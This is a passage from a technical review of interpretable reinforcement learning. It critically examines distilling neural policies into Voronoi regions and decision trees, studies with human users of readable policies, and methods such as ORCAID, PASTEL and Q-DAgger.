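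In *SimpleGoal*, an agent moves around a square with sides of length 1, trying to reach a goal in one corner (x and y both below 0.1) and avoid a pitfall in the middle (x and y both between 0.4 and 0.6). Each step moves it by up to 0.1 in each direction. The reward is ten times the progress towards the goal, plus 10 for arriving or minus 10 for entering the pitfall. The researchers ran the distillation 85 times and tested every copy from 1,000 random starting points. The copies' mean return was 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the teacher. Their median was much closer, at 15.4 against 17.0. Most of the shortfall in the mean came from about one run in seven. Those runs had an average return of −8.0, which suggests that the agent usually ended up in the pitfall.

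The best copy has 13 regions, and the paper prints all its formulas. A reader can therefore trace such a failure by hand, which nobody could do through the weights of a network. At (0.58, 0.70), just above the pitfall, the nearest codeword is (0.545, 0.817). Its formulas give −1.06 for x, which the limits on the action cut to −1, and −0.45 for y, so the agent moves to about (0.48, 0.66). There the nearest codeword is (0.425, 0.568), and its formulas move the agent straight down by the full 0.1, into the pitfall. This codeword lies inside the pitfall, so the region probably came from an episode that the teacher began or ended there.

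On *Mountain Car Continuous*, the 40 copies matched their teacher, with a mean return of 93.53 against 93.48. The return is 100 for reaching the flag, minus a tenth of the squared force at every step, so differences between successful runs mostly reflect how much force the car used. The copies varied more (a standard deviation of 1.3 against 0.08), but even the worst run, with a return of 71.1, reached the flag. In the paper's text, the copies have a higher median than the teacher, but the results table lists the same quartiles for both, probably because of a transcription error. The abstract's claim that the copies match or slightly outperform the original holds for the mountain car but not for *SimpleGoal*.

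The best mountain-car copy has 32 regions, with 160 numbers in all, and its weights are harder to interpret than they look. Deproost and colleagues say that the weights show how important each variable is. Consider the border between the regions of codewords (−0.592, 0.000) and (−0.534, −0.020), which a car at rest crosses at about x = −0.553:

- on the left of the border: −0.375x + 3.004v − 1.205 = −1.00
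- on the right of the border: 0.668x + 0.130v − 0.641 = −1.01

Both formulas give full force to the left, yet their weights for position have opposite signs, and one weight for velocity is 23 times the other. This is probably because the teacher pushes left with nearly full force throughout both regions. Many combinations of weights and constant produce about −1 over such a small area, and which one the algorithm finds depends partly on its random starting values. Position has hardly any effect in either region, but a reader who relied on the signs would conclude that it has opposite effects in the two.

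The same ambiguity undermines the merging step. The velocity weights differ by 2.9, far above the merging threshold of 0.3, so these two regions stay separate even though a single constant could replace both. Comparing the actions two formulas produce, rather than their weights, would work better and might well have left far fewer than 32 regions.

### Using the critic to place new regions

The follow-up paper *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) starts from the observation that some copying errors matter more than others. The same wrong force may be harmless on flat ground but wreck a spacecraft just before landing. The teacher's critic can help tell these cases apart. Using the critic brings the method closer to its predecessors from 2002 and 2004, which also used value estimates to divide the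 state space.

The new algorithm uses a fixed set of 100 teacher episodes. In each round it does the following:

1. It assigns every recorded state to the nearest codeword, now by straight-line distance, and fits each region's formula.
2. In each region, it marks as candidates all states that are farther than a minimum distance from the codeword.
3. For each candidate, it computes the action a that the region's formula gives, and asks the critic for Q(s, a). It keeps the candidates with the lowest values, between 50% and 80% of them depending on the task.
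4. It groups these states by k-means, trying several values of k from 2 upwards, and picks the k with the best silhouette score.
5. The centres of the clusters become new codewords, up to a limit per region and per round.

The silhouette score measures how clearly a clustering separates the data. For one state, let a be its average distance to the other states in its cluster and b its average distance to the states in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b). A state with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75. A state halfway between two clusters scores 0, and a state closer to the other cluster scores below 0. Averaging over all states gives the score for that k.

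The new codewords are averages, whereas the 2025 method used states that the teacher had visited. This hardly matters on the mountain car, but the average of several poses of a walking robot may be a pose the robot could never take. Akrour and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting their prototypes to visited states.

The ranking in step 3 has a more serious weakness, because a state can have a low value whatever the agent does there. In *SimpleGoal*, ignoring the discount that critics apply to later rewards, an agent that starts 1.2 from the goal and moves well collects 22 in total, 12 for progress and 10 for arriving. From a distance of 0.2, it collects only 12. Suppose the copy acts perfectly in the near state but makes a mistake in the far one that lowers its expected return from 22 to 15. The algorithm ranks the near state (12) as worse than the far one (15) and adds new regions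 where the copy is already perfect.

Deproost and colleagues want the critic to show "how much worse" the copy's actions are. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures this, where V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s. In the example, the advantage is 0 in the near state and −7 in the far one, which ranks the two states correctly. Using the advantage would take little extra work. A TD3 teacher always takes the same action in a given state, so V(s) is the critic's value for the teacher's own action, which the recorded data already contain.

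Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) had already used the advantage for distillation in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*. They fitted a single linear policy, which scores each action in a fixed list and converts the scores to probabilities. Their training objective rewards actions with a high advantage and penalises differences from the teacher's probabilities. The objective comes from a theorem that limits how far the linear policy's return can fall below the teacher's, using the linear policy's average advantage and its distance from the teacher's probabilities.

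On a pendulum task with 100 possible actions, where small errors soon lead to failure, adding the advantage raised the average return and made it less variable. On a mountain car task with 50 possible forces, plain copying was enough, and one linear policy came close to the teacher, though it still has around 150 numbers because it computes a score for every force. The mountain car is therefore a weak test of the critic and of the need for regions.

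The critic-driven algorithm also lacks the error threshold of the 2025 version. If a region contains states beyond the minimum distance, some share of them always has the lowest values, and the clustering returns at least two centres. The critic therefore influences where new codewords go, but not whether a region gets any. A large enough region will split even if one formula copies the policy perfectly there.

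### Fewer regions, but a weaker walker

Deproost and colleagues ran the new method 20 times on each of four tasks, alongside a variant that picks new codewords at random. They added *LunarLander*, in which a spacecraft must land gently, and *BipedalWalker*, in which a two-legged robot must walk. The table shows mean returns and numbers of regions.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Teacher's return | Return, critic | Return, random | Regions, critic | Regions, random |
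|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 2 | 15.2 ± 0.13 | 13.5 ± 1.79 | 13.4 ± 1.22 | 3.6 ± 0.65 | 6.4 ± 1.83 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 93.7 ± 0.02 | 90.8 ± 1.10 | 91.9 ± 0.93 | 5.8 ± 0.85 | 14.4 ± 3.30 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 161.8 ± 8.28 | 154.8 ± 24.91 | 160.8 ± 12.04 | 55.9 ± 3.71 | 152.0 ± 9.41 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 313.0 ± 4.14 | 226.0 ± 39.41 | 195.1 ± 21.96 | 116.7 ± 6.36 | 363.8 ± 19.64 |

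On the mountain car, a copy with about six regions now performs nearly as well as the earlier method's best copy, which has 32. The copies achieve 96% of their teacher's return on the lander but only 72% on the walker.

According to the text, random placement does slightly better on every task except *BipedalWalker*. But in the table, the critic version is also ahead on *SimpleGoal*, by 13.5 to 13.4. That gap is far smaller than the variation between runs, so it is best read as a tie. The six-point difference on the lander is also small relative to the spread. The critic version is clearly ahead only on the walker.

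The critic version's more consistent benefit is its smaller size, since random placement needs between 1.8 and 3.1 times as many regions. The comparison can't show that the critic causes this, because the critic version also places its codewords at the centres of clusters. A centre has more states within the minimum distance than a randomly chosen state, which may lie at the edge of its region, so fewer codewords are enough to cover the data regardless of the critic. A fairer test would keep the clustering and replace only the ranking, for instance with one based on the size of the copying error or on the advantage.

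The walker's result has several possible causes, and the experiments don't separate them. Linear formulas may be too simple for some phases of a step. The method clones the policy without DAgger, so errors can compound. Nearest-codeword lookup may also work badly when the state has 24 numbers. Adding regions evidently doesn't solve the problem, since the random variant has three times as many and walks worse.

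Even the smaller copy is far too long to read. Each of the walker's 117 regions has a codeword of 24 numbers and four formulas of 25 numbers each, for a total of roughly 14,500 numbers. The lander's copy has nearly 1,500 numbers across 56 regions, and a typical mountain-car copy has about 30 numbers in all.

### A mountain-car policy in three formulas

With a larger minimum distance, one run on the mountain car produced only three regions:

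| Region | Weight of x | Weight of v | Constant | Codeword (x, v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −8.972 | 30.034 | −6.660 | (−0.880, 0.002) |
| Middle | −1.846 | 39.945 | −1.567 | (−0.573, 0.000) |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | (−0.175, 0.044) |

(The paper prints the position of the right-hand codeword as −175, which lies far outside the track, so −0.175 is a guess.)

The car starts near the bottom of the valley, in the middle region, where the force is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567. At rest at x = −0.55, the position term is 1.015 and the force is 1.015 − 1.567 = −0.55, so the engine pushes left. At the same position, the force becomes positive once the car moves right faster than about 0.014, and at v = 0.03 the velocity term adds 1.20, which brings the force to +0.65. If the car is rolling left at 0.02, the formula gives −1.35, which the limits cut to −1. So from rest the policy always backs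 up the left slope first, and it pushes right only once the car is moving right fast enough.

At about x = −0.73 the car crosses into the left region. Deproost and colleagues report that the force changes from left to right at about x = −0.828, where the region's formula gives zero force when v = −0.026. The engine therefore starts pushing right while the car is still rolling up the left slope. This stops the car sooner and sends it back down with more force. The car re-enters the middle region moving right, so the middle region's formula now accelerates it to the right. On the right-hand slope, the third region's controller applies full force all the way to the flag.

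These weights are informative, unlike those on the valley floor in the 32-region copy, because the force changes within the region. The weights depend on the units of each variable, so comparing the variables' effects also requires their ranges. In the middle region, velocity can change the force by 5.6 (a weight of 40 over a range of 0.14), and position can change it by 0.7 (a weight of 1.8 over about 0.38 of the track). Velocity therefore has about eight times as much effect as position, although its weight is more than twenty times as large.

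A reader can also use the formulas to predict what the controller would do in situations that no recorded run contains. The border between the middle and right regions is around x = −0.35. If something stopped the car there, the controller would apply a force of about −0.9 just to the left of the border and +1 just to the right. An engineer might want to know about this jump before using the controller on a real machine. Deproost and colleagues suggest testing other starting points and disturbances in this way, but they show only one successful run of the three-region policy and don't report its average return.

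### Borders that are hard to describe

The three regions are easy to describe because they form vertical bands: below −0.73, from −0.73 to about −0.35, and above that. Velocity hardly affects the borders, since its range is so small compared with that of position. In general, the border between two codewords p and q consists of the states at equal distance from both. With straight-line distance, this is a flat cut through the space:

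2(q − p)·s = ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

For the left and middle codewords, this gives 0.614x − 0.004v = −0.446, or x ≈ −0.73. Each region is the set of states on its side of every cut. In two dimensions, a region has fewer than six neighbours on average, so its description is short. In 24 dimensions, each of the walker's 117 regions could border all the others. Describing one region could then take 116 inequalities with 25 numbers each, almost all of them slanted cuts that mix joint angles with speeds. The Manhattan distance used in the 2025 version makes regions even harder to describe, because its borders can also bend.

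A reader can't tell from a codeword alone where its region ends, because that depends on where all the other codewords are. Deproost and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and hoped for regions with borders parallel to the axes, like those of decision trees. In their 2026 paper, they again left the description of borders to future work.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) also uses one linear controller per region, but defines the borders explicitly. Its algorithm searches for slanted cuts that let linear formulas fit the teacher's actions well on both sides, merges regions that one formula can cover, and uses DAgger. In the mountain car example, two rules performed as well as the teacher. On a pendulum, a typical condition is −0.24y − 0.97 × (angular velocity) ≤ −0.60, which takes some effort to picture but is complete as written.

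The ORCAID results suggest that measuring distance is only part of the difficulty with larger robots. ORCAID assigns states to regions without measuring distance, but it kept only 78% of the teacher's return on the HalfCheetah, whose state has 17 numbers. The HalfCheetah model also had a size of 3,215 by ORCAID's measure, which counts weights and conditions, compared with 24 for the mountain car model.

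### When every codeword is about equally far away

More dimensions cause a separate problem for methods that rely on distance. *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1998) proved that, under broad conditions, the nearest and farthest points in a data set become almost equally distant from a query point as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose, for example, that each coordinate is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per dimension, so with m dimensions its average grows in proportion to m but its standard deviation only in proportion to √m. The standard deviation divided by the average is about 1.18/√m, which is 84% for two dimensions, 24% for 24 and 12% for 100.

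Beyer and colleagues also measured the effect with a million random points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it was only four times as far. When distances are that similar, a small change in the state, or in the scale of one variable, can change which codeword is nearest and so which formula controls the robot.

Walking robots may be an exception. Beyer and colleagues found that when data varied in only two directions, distances behaved as they do in two dimensions, however many numbers described each point. The joints of a walking robot move together in a repeating cycle, so the states it visits probably fill only a small part of the 24-dimensional space. The Ant walked with only ten prototypes even though its state has 28 numbers, which fits this explanation. But a robot that stumbles leaves its usual cycle,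 and then the nearest codeword may be a poor guide.

The nearest point can be meaningful even when distances are similar. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives examples with noisy data in which the contrast between distances vanishes, but the nearest point is still very likely to be the true neighbour. Whether the true neighbour is found depends on how fast the real differences grow relative to the noise as dimensions are added.

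For controllers, the bigger problem may be that distance doesn't account for what each number in a state represents. Deproost and colleagues point out that two states can count as similar when they differ in only one number. For a walking robot, that number might indicate whether a foot is on the ground.

Plotting the codewords doesn't solve the problem. For the walker, Deproost and colleagues plot them by the body's horizontal and vertical speed, and find clusters at horizontal speeds of about 0.2 and 0.7. They admit that the clusters are hard to interpret, because 22 other variables could explain them. Two codewords that are close together in the plot may correspond to quite different poses, and states from many regions can share the same point, so a reader can't tell which formula applies at a given pair of speeds.

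Their plot of the lander, which shows two of the eight variables, looks more informative. Codewords cluster near the ground and at the height where the descent begins, and Deproost and colleagues take this as a sign of more complex behaviour there. The clusters could also form simply because the teacher's data contain more states from those places, since the algorithm splits large regions whether or not their formulas fit.

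Neither paper tested whether people understand the result. The 2025 paper explains who should benefit, from the engineers who test a controller to the factory workers who use it, but none of these people saw the formulas. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also left a survey of people for later and had six language models rate their rules instead. The models rated the rules above ordinary decision trees on most tasks, but not on HalfCheetah.

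## Decision trees trained directly and tested on people

Decision trees avoid the problem of hard-to-describe borders, and researchers have tested them on people more directly than any other kind of readable policy. They are harder to train, because the usual fitting procedure needs recorded states labeled with the right action. A controller that learns from reward has no such labels, and the states it visits change as it learns.

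### Why a threshold has no gradient

Gradient descent only works if a tiny change in a number affects the result. Suppose a tree for the mountain car pushes right if v is above 0.010, and a run visits velocities of −0.020, 0.004 and 0.013. Raising the threshold to 0.011 changes none of the three actions, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for moving the threshold. Raising it past 0.013 reverses one action. The choice of variable has the same problem, since there is nothing halfway between testing position and testing velocity.

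Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by making every question smooth. Suárez and Lutsko had done the same for ordinary prediction in 1999. For a state x, each node computes:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here β contains one weight per state variable, φ is the threshold and α sets how steep the transition is. The result, a sigmoid, lies between 0 and 1. A share μ of the decision goes down the "yes" branch and the rest goes down the "no" branch. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the policy averages the leaves according to the shares that reach them. With one node and two leaves, the probability of action a is:

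π(a|x) = μ(x) · p_yes(a) + (1 − μ(x)) · p_no(a)

A small change in the threshold now changes the action probabilities slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the whole tree at once. The size of the effect is proportional to μ(1 − μ), which is largest when the node's μ is 0.5 and almost zero when μ is close to 0 or 1.

Silva and colleagues trained these trees by policy gradient, which makes actions more probable when a high return follows them. They compared it with the main alternative, Q-learning, which stores value estimates in the leaves instead of probabilities. The test task was a row of four states, where the agent earns a reward in the middle two and the run ends at either edge. The best threshold is 2.5, between the two middle states. With the rest of the tree already set correctly, the Q-learning updates were zero at five thresholds, four of them wrong, so training could get stuck.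 The policy-gradient updates were zero at only one threshold, either 2.465 or 2.535 depending on the starting state. This is a good reason to prefer policy gradient, though it comes from a single tiny task.

### What hardening changes

The smooth tree is no easier to read than a small network, because every node uses all the variables and every leaf affects every action. After training, Silva and colleagues therefore harden it into an ordinary tree:

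1. At each node, they keep only the variable with the largest weight, and divide the threshold by that weight.
2. They replace the smooth share with a plain yes or no.
3. At each leaf, they keep only the most probable action.

Suppose a mountain-car tree has one node, and both variables are rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The weights are 0.8 for position and 1.0 for velocity, the threshold is 0.2 and the steepness is 4. The "yes" leaf pushes right with probability 0.9 and the "no" leaf with probability 0.2. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.4, the weighted sum is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so μ = 1 / (1 + exp(0.8)) = 0.31. The probability of pushing right is 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.2 = 0.42, so the car usually pushes left. The hardened node tests only whether velocity is above 0.2. Since velocity is 0.4, the car now always pushes right at this point.

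The table shows how much this reduced performance on four tasks. A rule list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action, so it reads as a series of "if this, do that, otherwise go on". The last column shows the results for an ordinary tree that Silva and colleagues fitted to the recorded actions of the best policy on each task.

| Task | Smooth tree | Hardened tree | Hardened rule list | Network | Cloned tree |
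|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 499.5 | 414.4 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88 | −78.4 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −39.8 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

Only the smooth trees, which nobody can read, support the abstract's claim that the method equals or outperforms a neural network on every task. The readable trees performed about as well as the network on cart pole and much better on wildfire tracking, but failed on the lander. The abstract also mentions rewards up to seven times higher than those of a "batch-trained" tree, meaning one trained by plain cloning, which later results with DAgger show is a weak baseline.

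The wildfire tree shows how reading a policy can reveal its limitations. It directs drones towards two spreading fires but never sends them south or east. This works in simulation because the fires always spread from southeast to northwest. Anyone who read the tree before using it on real fires would see that it can't follow a fire spreading south or east.

### Fifteen people with a tree, a list and a network

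Silva and colleagues then gave 15 people an online questionnaire about cart pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each participant received a hardened tree, a hardened rule list and a network. For each of these policies, they worked out which action it would take in five given states. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale. The researchers also timed participants on each set of five states.

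The type of policy had a clear effect on the ratings (F(2,28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001). Participants rated both the tree (t = 6.02) and the list (t = 4.24) above the network. Policy type also affected the time taken (Friedman's Q(2) = 26, p < 0.0001), and participants were faster with the tree (z = −4.07) and the list (z = −5.23) than with the network.

The paper doesn't give effect sizes, but they can be calculated from these statistics. Leaving aside differences between people, the type of policy accounts for about 58% of the variation in the ratings. For the times, Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, is about 0.87. It would be 1 if the three policies had ranked in the same order by time for all 15 participants. Both effects are large, so the small sample is not the main worry.

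A bigger limitation is that Silva and colleagues report ratings and times but not how many answers were right, so we can't tell whether the fast answers were correct. They also simplified the trained network before showing it to participants, reducing its weights to just two values to spare them a frustrating calculation. This probably favored the network in the comparison, since participants who saw the full version afterwards said they would have given up on it. But the best cart-pole network had no hidden layers, so they would have been giving up on a fairly simple formula with awkward numbers. The study shows that people find it easier to answer a few yes-or-no questions than to add up weighted sums, but not that they understood how the cart balances the pole.

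### Hardening during training

The loss on the lander arises because the algorithm trains a smooth tree but the reader gets a hard one. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduced a way to avoid this, and *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) developed it further. Their continuous control trees already make hard decisions during training. If the smooth version of a node gives 0.95, the state goes entirely down the "yes" branch, just as it will in the finished tree. When the algorithm computes the gradient, it treats the output as the smooth 0.95. This makes the gradient approximate, but the rewards used in training come from the same hard tree that the reader gets.

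As in the policies of Deproost and colleagues, the leaves contain linear formulas, so the tree can produce continuous actions. To keep the formulas short, each can use only a fixed number of state variables, and training selects which ones.

Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on two standard control tasks and four driving tasks. In the two ring tasks and the figure-8, one controlled car has to smooth the flow of simulated traffic. All results are averages over five training runs. The trees in the third column have leaf formulas that use all variables, and those in the fourth column have leaf formulas that use two. The copied trees have constant actions in their leaves.

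| Task | Copied with DAgger | Hardened after training | Hardened during training | Best of three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 776.6 | 84.0 | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Lunar lander | 184.7 | −126.6 | 258.4 | 298.5 |
| Lane keeping | 395.2 | −39,826.4 | 458.5 | 478.2 |
| Single-lane ring | 121.5 | 97.9 | 121.9 | 121.8 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,249.4 | 639.6 | 1,280.4 | 1,239.5 |
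| Figure-8 | 1,113.8 | 245.5 | 1,088.6 | 1,104.3 |

Hardening the smooth trees after training ruined most of these policies. On lane keeping, the smooth tree had scored 469.7 before it was hardened. The trees hardened during training scored close to the best network on every task except the lander, where they still passed the 200 points that count as a successful landing.

The headline 33% improvement over networks comes from the multi-lane ring, where Paleja and colleagues compare their best tree with the average of three networks, one of which did very badly. The tree is only about 3% better than the best network. The claim that the trees need 300 to 600 times fewer parameters also depends on which network they are compared with. On lane keeping, a network with 127 parameters scored 474.7, slightly more than the two-variable tree, which has 125 parameters.

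It is also unclear whether direct training beats copying. The formulas give the directly trained trees an advantage over the copied ones. Paleja and colleagues also directly trained trees with constant actions, which beat the DAgger copies on three tasks and lost on the other three. On some tasks, DAgger did much better than plain cloning. On the lander, a 256-leaf tree from plain cloning scored −285.5, while a 32-leaf tree from DAgger scored 184.7.

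### Reading and checking a landing

Paleja and colleagues print a lander tree with eight leaves and one variable per formula. One path applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0. The commands are then:

- main engine: 2.1 × angle + 0.2
- side engines: 9.8 × angle − 0.5

At an angle of 0.1, the main engine gets 0.41 and the side engines get 0.48. At an angle of zero, the side engines get −0.5 and push the other way. A reader can work out what the lander does with three comparisons and two multiplications, and the conditions show exactly where the formulas apply, which a codeword does not.

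Using fewer variables in each formula lowered the trees' scores. Eight-leaf trees with one variable per formula, the easiest to read, averaged 190.1, just below the mark for a successful landing. With two variables they scored 258.4, with three 275.8, and with all eight 300.5, which is as good as the largest network. Two variables per formula seems a reasonable compromise between readability and performance.

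Trees like this are also easy to check by computer. Each leaf covers a box in the state space, and a linear formula has its highest and lowest values at the corners of the box. In the leaf above, if the angle stays between −0.05 and 0.05, the side-engine command must lie between −0.99 and −0.01. The check takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of variables, whereas exact checks of neural networks can become impractically slow. An engineer could confirm this way that a car never accelerates hard when a person is within five metres. Confirming that the car never hits the person is much harder, because that depends on how the situation develops after the command.

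Paleja and colleagues also simulated two stretches of American motorway, where the state has 19 numbers. On I-94 in Michigan, a tree with four leaves and two variables per formula had the highest return of all the policies tested. It completed ten test drives without a collision, a hard brake or an unsafe lane change, while the largest network had one collision and two hard brakes. But the other four trees made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes, and a mid-sized network made none, so a policy wasn't safe just because it was a tree. Over ten drives on I-280 in California, two of the trees with two variables per formula had significantly higher returns than all three networks.

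### A second test with users

The user study by Paleja and colleagues had 34 participants, each of whom worked with a tree, the same kind of tree written out as a paragraph of rules, and a network. For each policy, participants calculated the acceleration and lane-change commands in three traffic situations, which gave an accuracy score out of six. They also filled in a 13-item questionnaire on how interpretable each policy was. Some participants saw the multi-lane ring and others the I-94, with or without a picture of the traffic.

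Participants got more answers right with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001 for each). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any measure. The paper's text gives significance levels but no effect sizes.

Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic improved participants' performance, though both were expected to. Participants were most accurate and fastest on the first situation, perhaps because they got tired later or because it had fewer cars. Accuracy was slightly lower with the picture, which suggests that people treated the task as arithmetic and made little use of what they knew about driving. As in the earlier study and the Ms. Pac-Man task, they could see the policy throughout. They didn't have to predict how the car would behave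 once the tree was out of sight, or where it might fail.

### Letting the algorithm choose the questions

Smooth trees and continuous control trees have a fixed shape, so someone has to choose the number of leaves before training. Too many leaves produce redundant questions, and a tree with too few may be unable to represent a good policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* proposed in 2021 that the agent should learn how many questions to ask. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) explains why this is so difficult.

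Their main example is a two-by-two grid, with x and y each running from 0 to 2. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every action it takes in the goal cell at the bottom right. It sees only an upper and a lower bound for x and y, not its exact position. It can either move or ask a question, and it receives a small fixed reward or penalty for each question.

Suppose the agent starts in the top left cell, with only the information that x and y are between 0 and 2. It tests whether x is at most 1, finds that it is, and moves right. The move resets the bounds, so the agent has to test again. This time x is greater than 1, and the agent moves down into the goal. If the agent always responds to the same bounds in the same way, its behaviour is a decision tree, with tests as nodes and moves as leaves. The tree in this example has a single test, and the agent moves right if x is at most 1 and down otherwise.

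The agent must not see its real position, because it could then move without asking any questions and there would be no tree. Kohler and colleagues point out that this makes tree-building a decision problem with partial information, which is a known type of problem. The agent also can't remember earlier steps or act randomly. Finding the best policy under these restrictions is NP-hard even when all the rules of the task are known, so no known efficient method works in every case.

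This is hard for a learning algorithm because all four cells look the same before the first question. The value of going down from there depends on which cell the agent is probably in, and that depends on its policy. Because the policy keeps changing during training, correcting one estimate can make others wrong.

If each question earns 0.5 and later rewards lose 1% of their value per step, the paper's formulas show that the best policy without memory tosses a coin between right and down instead of following a decision tree. The coin toss is worth about 98, because it soon reaches the goal from anywhere and spends no time on questions. The one-question tree is worth about 74. Always going down is worth about 50, because it reaches the goal from only half the cells.

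Kohler and colleagues tried 100 rewards for asking, all in the range where the one-question tree is best, and trained each of several standard algorithms 100 times per value. The most common result was a tree with no questions that always made the same move. Versions with a helper that had access to the real position during training found the right tree more often, but not reliably. In a wider search over training settings, Q-learning found it in only 3% of runs. When the same algorithm was given its position, it found the best policy in 50%. The gap is large, although even 50% is low for four cells, which suggests that many of the settings were poor in either case.

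They also found that the same algorithms consistently found the best tree in a classification task. There, the agent labels examples, and each new example is drawn at random regardless of what it did before. Its actions therefore don't affect which states lie behind a given set of bounds, and the bounds are all the information it needs. This result is good evidence that partial information causes the failures, although classification is also easier because actions have no later consequences.

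The cart pole test had a maximum score of 200 and limited trees to two questions per decision. The best version of the method averaged 139. Individual runs reached 175, but the trees it produced most often were useless. Some, for example, always pushed the cart in the same direction. A typical tree copied from a network scored 185, and the best, made with VIPER, scored 200. VIPER weights states by the teacher's critic, as Q-DAgger does. The 2021 paper had found direct training and copying about equally good. Kohler and colleagues had to guess how that paper limited tree depth, so they tried several ways.

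Copying can also miss the best tree, even on the grid. Once the agent has reached the goal, several actions are equally good, so a perfect teacher may go right, down and left in different cells. A tree with one question has only two leaves and can't copy three actions. Copying often failed to find the best tree when the teacher always chose the first of several equally good actions, but nearly always succeeded when the teacher chose among them at random. Akrour and colleagues argued in 2020 that a simple policy may need a different strategy from its teacher's, and here the difference is only in how the teacher breaks ties.

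Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on copying or on trees with a fixed shape. Their experiments don't test smooth trees, so the results don't contradict Silva or Paleja. But fixed-shape trees can also be difficult to train. According to Kohler and colleagues, *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) found that direct training often needs extra measures to match copying, such as changing the batch size during training. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* avoids smooth nodes and repeatedly applies ordinary tree-fitting rules to improve the policy. It also needs no teacher, which is useful when no good network is available.

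### Choosing a tree by preference

All these methods try to find one good tree, but many trees may have similar returns, and people may disagree about which is most useful. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) proposed PASTEL, an algorithm that asks users which trees they prefer. It describes each tree by a few features, such as its return, its depth, its number of leaves and whether it uses a particular state variable. It assumes the user's liking for a tree is a weighted sum of these features, and estimates the weights from the user's choices between pairs of trees.

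For example, suppose a user gives equal weight to return and compactness, both measured from 0 to 1. A large tree scores 1.0 and 0.2, for a total of 0.60. A small one scores 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 0.85. PASTEL's model of choice is:

P(small over large) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(0.60 − 0.85)))

With β = 10, this user picks the small tree 92% of the time rather than every time, because the model allows for inconsistent answers.

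PASTEL starts with trees copied from a network by VIPER at various depths, and then repeats the following steps:

1. It discards every tree that another tree beats or equals on all features, since a choice between them would reveal nothing about trade-offs.
2. It shows the user the pair whose outcome is most uncertain under its current estimates of the weights.
3. It adjusts these estimates to fit the user's choice.
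4. It creates new trees by swapping and altering parts of existing ones, and keeps those that score well under the new estimates.

The last step doesn't use gradients. Milani and colleagues rejected smooth trees because hardening them loses too much performance.

No people took part in the tests. Milani and colleagues made up 35 sets of preference weights for each of two tasks, and a program used each set to generate the answers. Scores were scaled so that 1 was the best score found by a search using the true weights. PASTEL's trees reached 0.99 on cart pole after 20 choices and 0.98 on a simple driving task with potholes after 40. Without new trees, the scores fell to 0.89 and 0.94. Choosing the pairs at random made almost no difference, so the careful selection in step 2 seems unnecessary on these tasks.

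These results show that the algorithm can recover preferences that have exactly the form it assumes. Real users might care about something that isn't among the features, or reject any tree below a certain return, however small the tree is. The paper also reports that PASTEL performs well when answers are inconsistent, but that test is hard to interpret because it used β values of 10, 30 and 50 for the "easy", "medium" and "hard" conditions, while in the printed formula a higher β makes the answers more consistent.

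A study with real users would also have to check whether people understand the trees they choose. Someone might prefer a shallow tree because it looks simple, but still be unable to predict when it will drop the pole.

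## Decision trees copied from neural networks and scored without people

A computer can copy a network into a tree within minutes, so researchers can make many more readable policies than they could show to people. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues (March 2025) made about 40,000 copies and scored their readability without any participants. Researchers can use this method to compare trees, formulas and small networks across many tasks, as long as the scores reflect what people find readable.

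### Mistakes that matter and mistakes that don't

A small tree can't copy a large network perfectly, so it matters which actions it gets wrong. DAgger counts every wrong action as one error, however much reward it loses. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses a corridor to show how misleading this can be. The teacher starts in the middle, walks left and takes a side exit just before the end, for a reward of 30. Reaching the right-hand end gives a reward of 29.5. A policy that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the exit, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. A policy that always walks right earns 29.5, even though its fidelity is far lower because it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere.

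Their remedy, Q-DAgger, weights each state by how much the worst action there would cost:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a)

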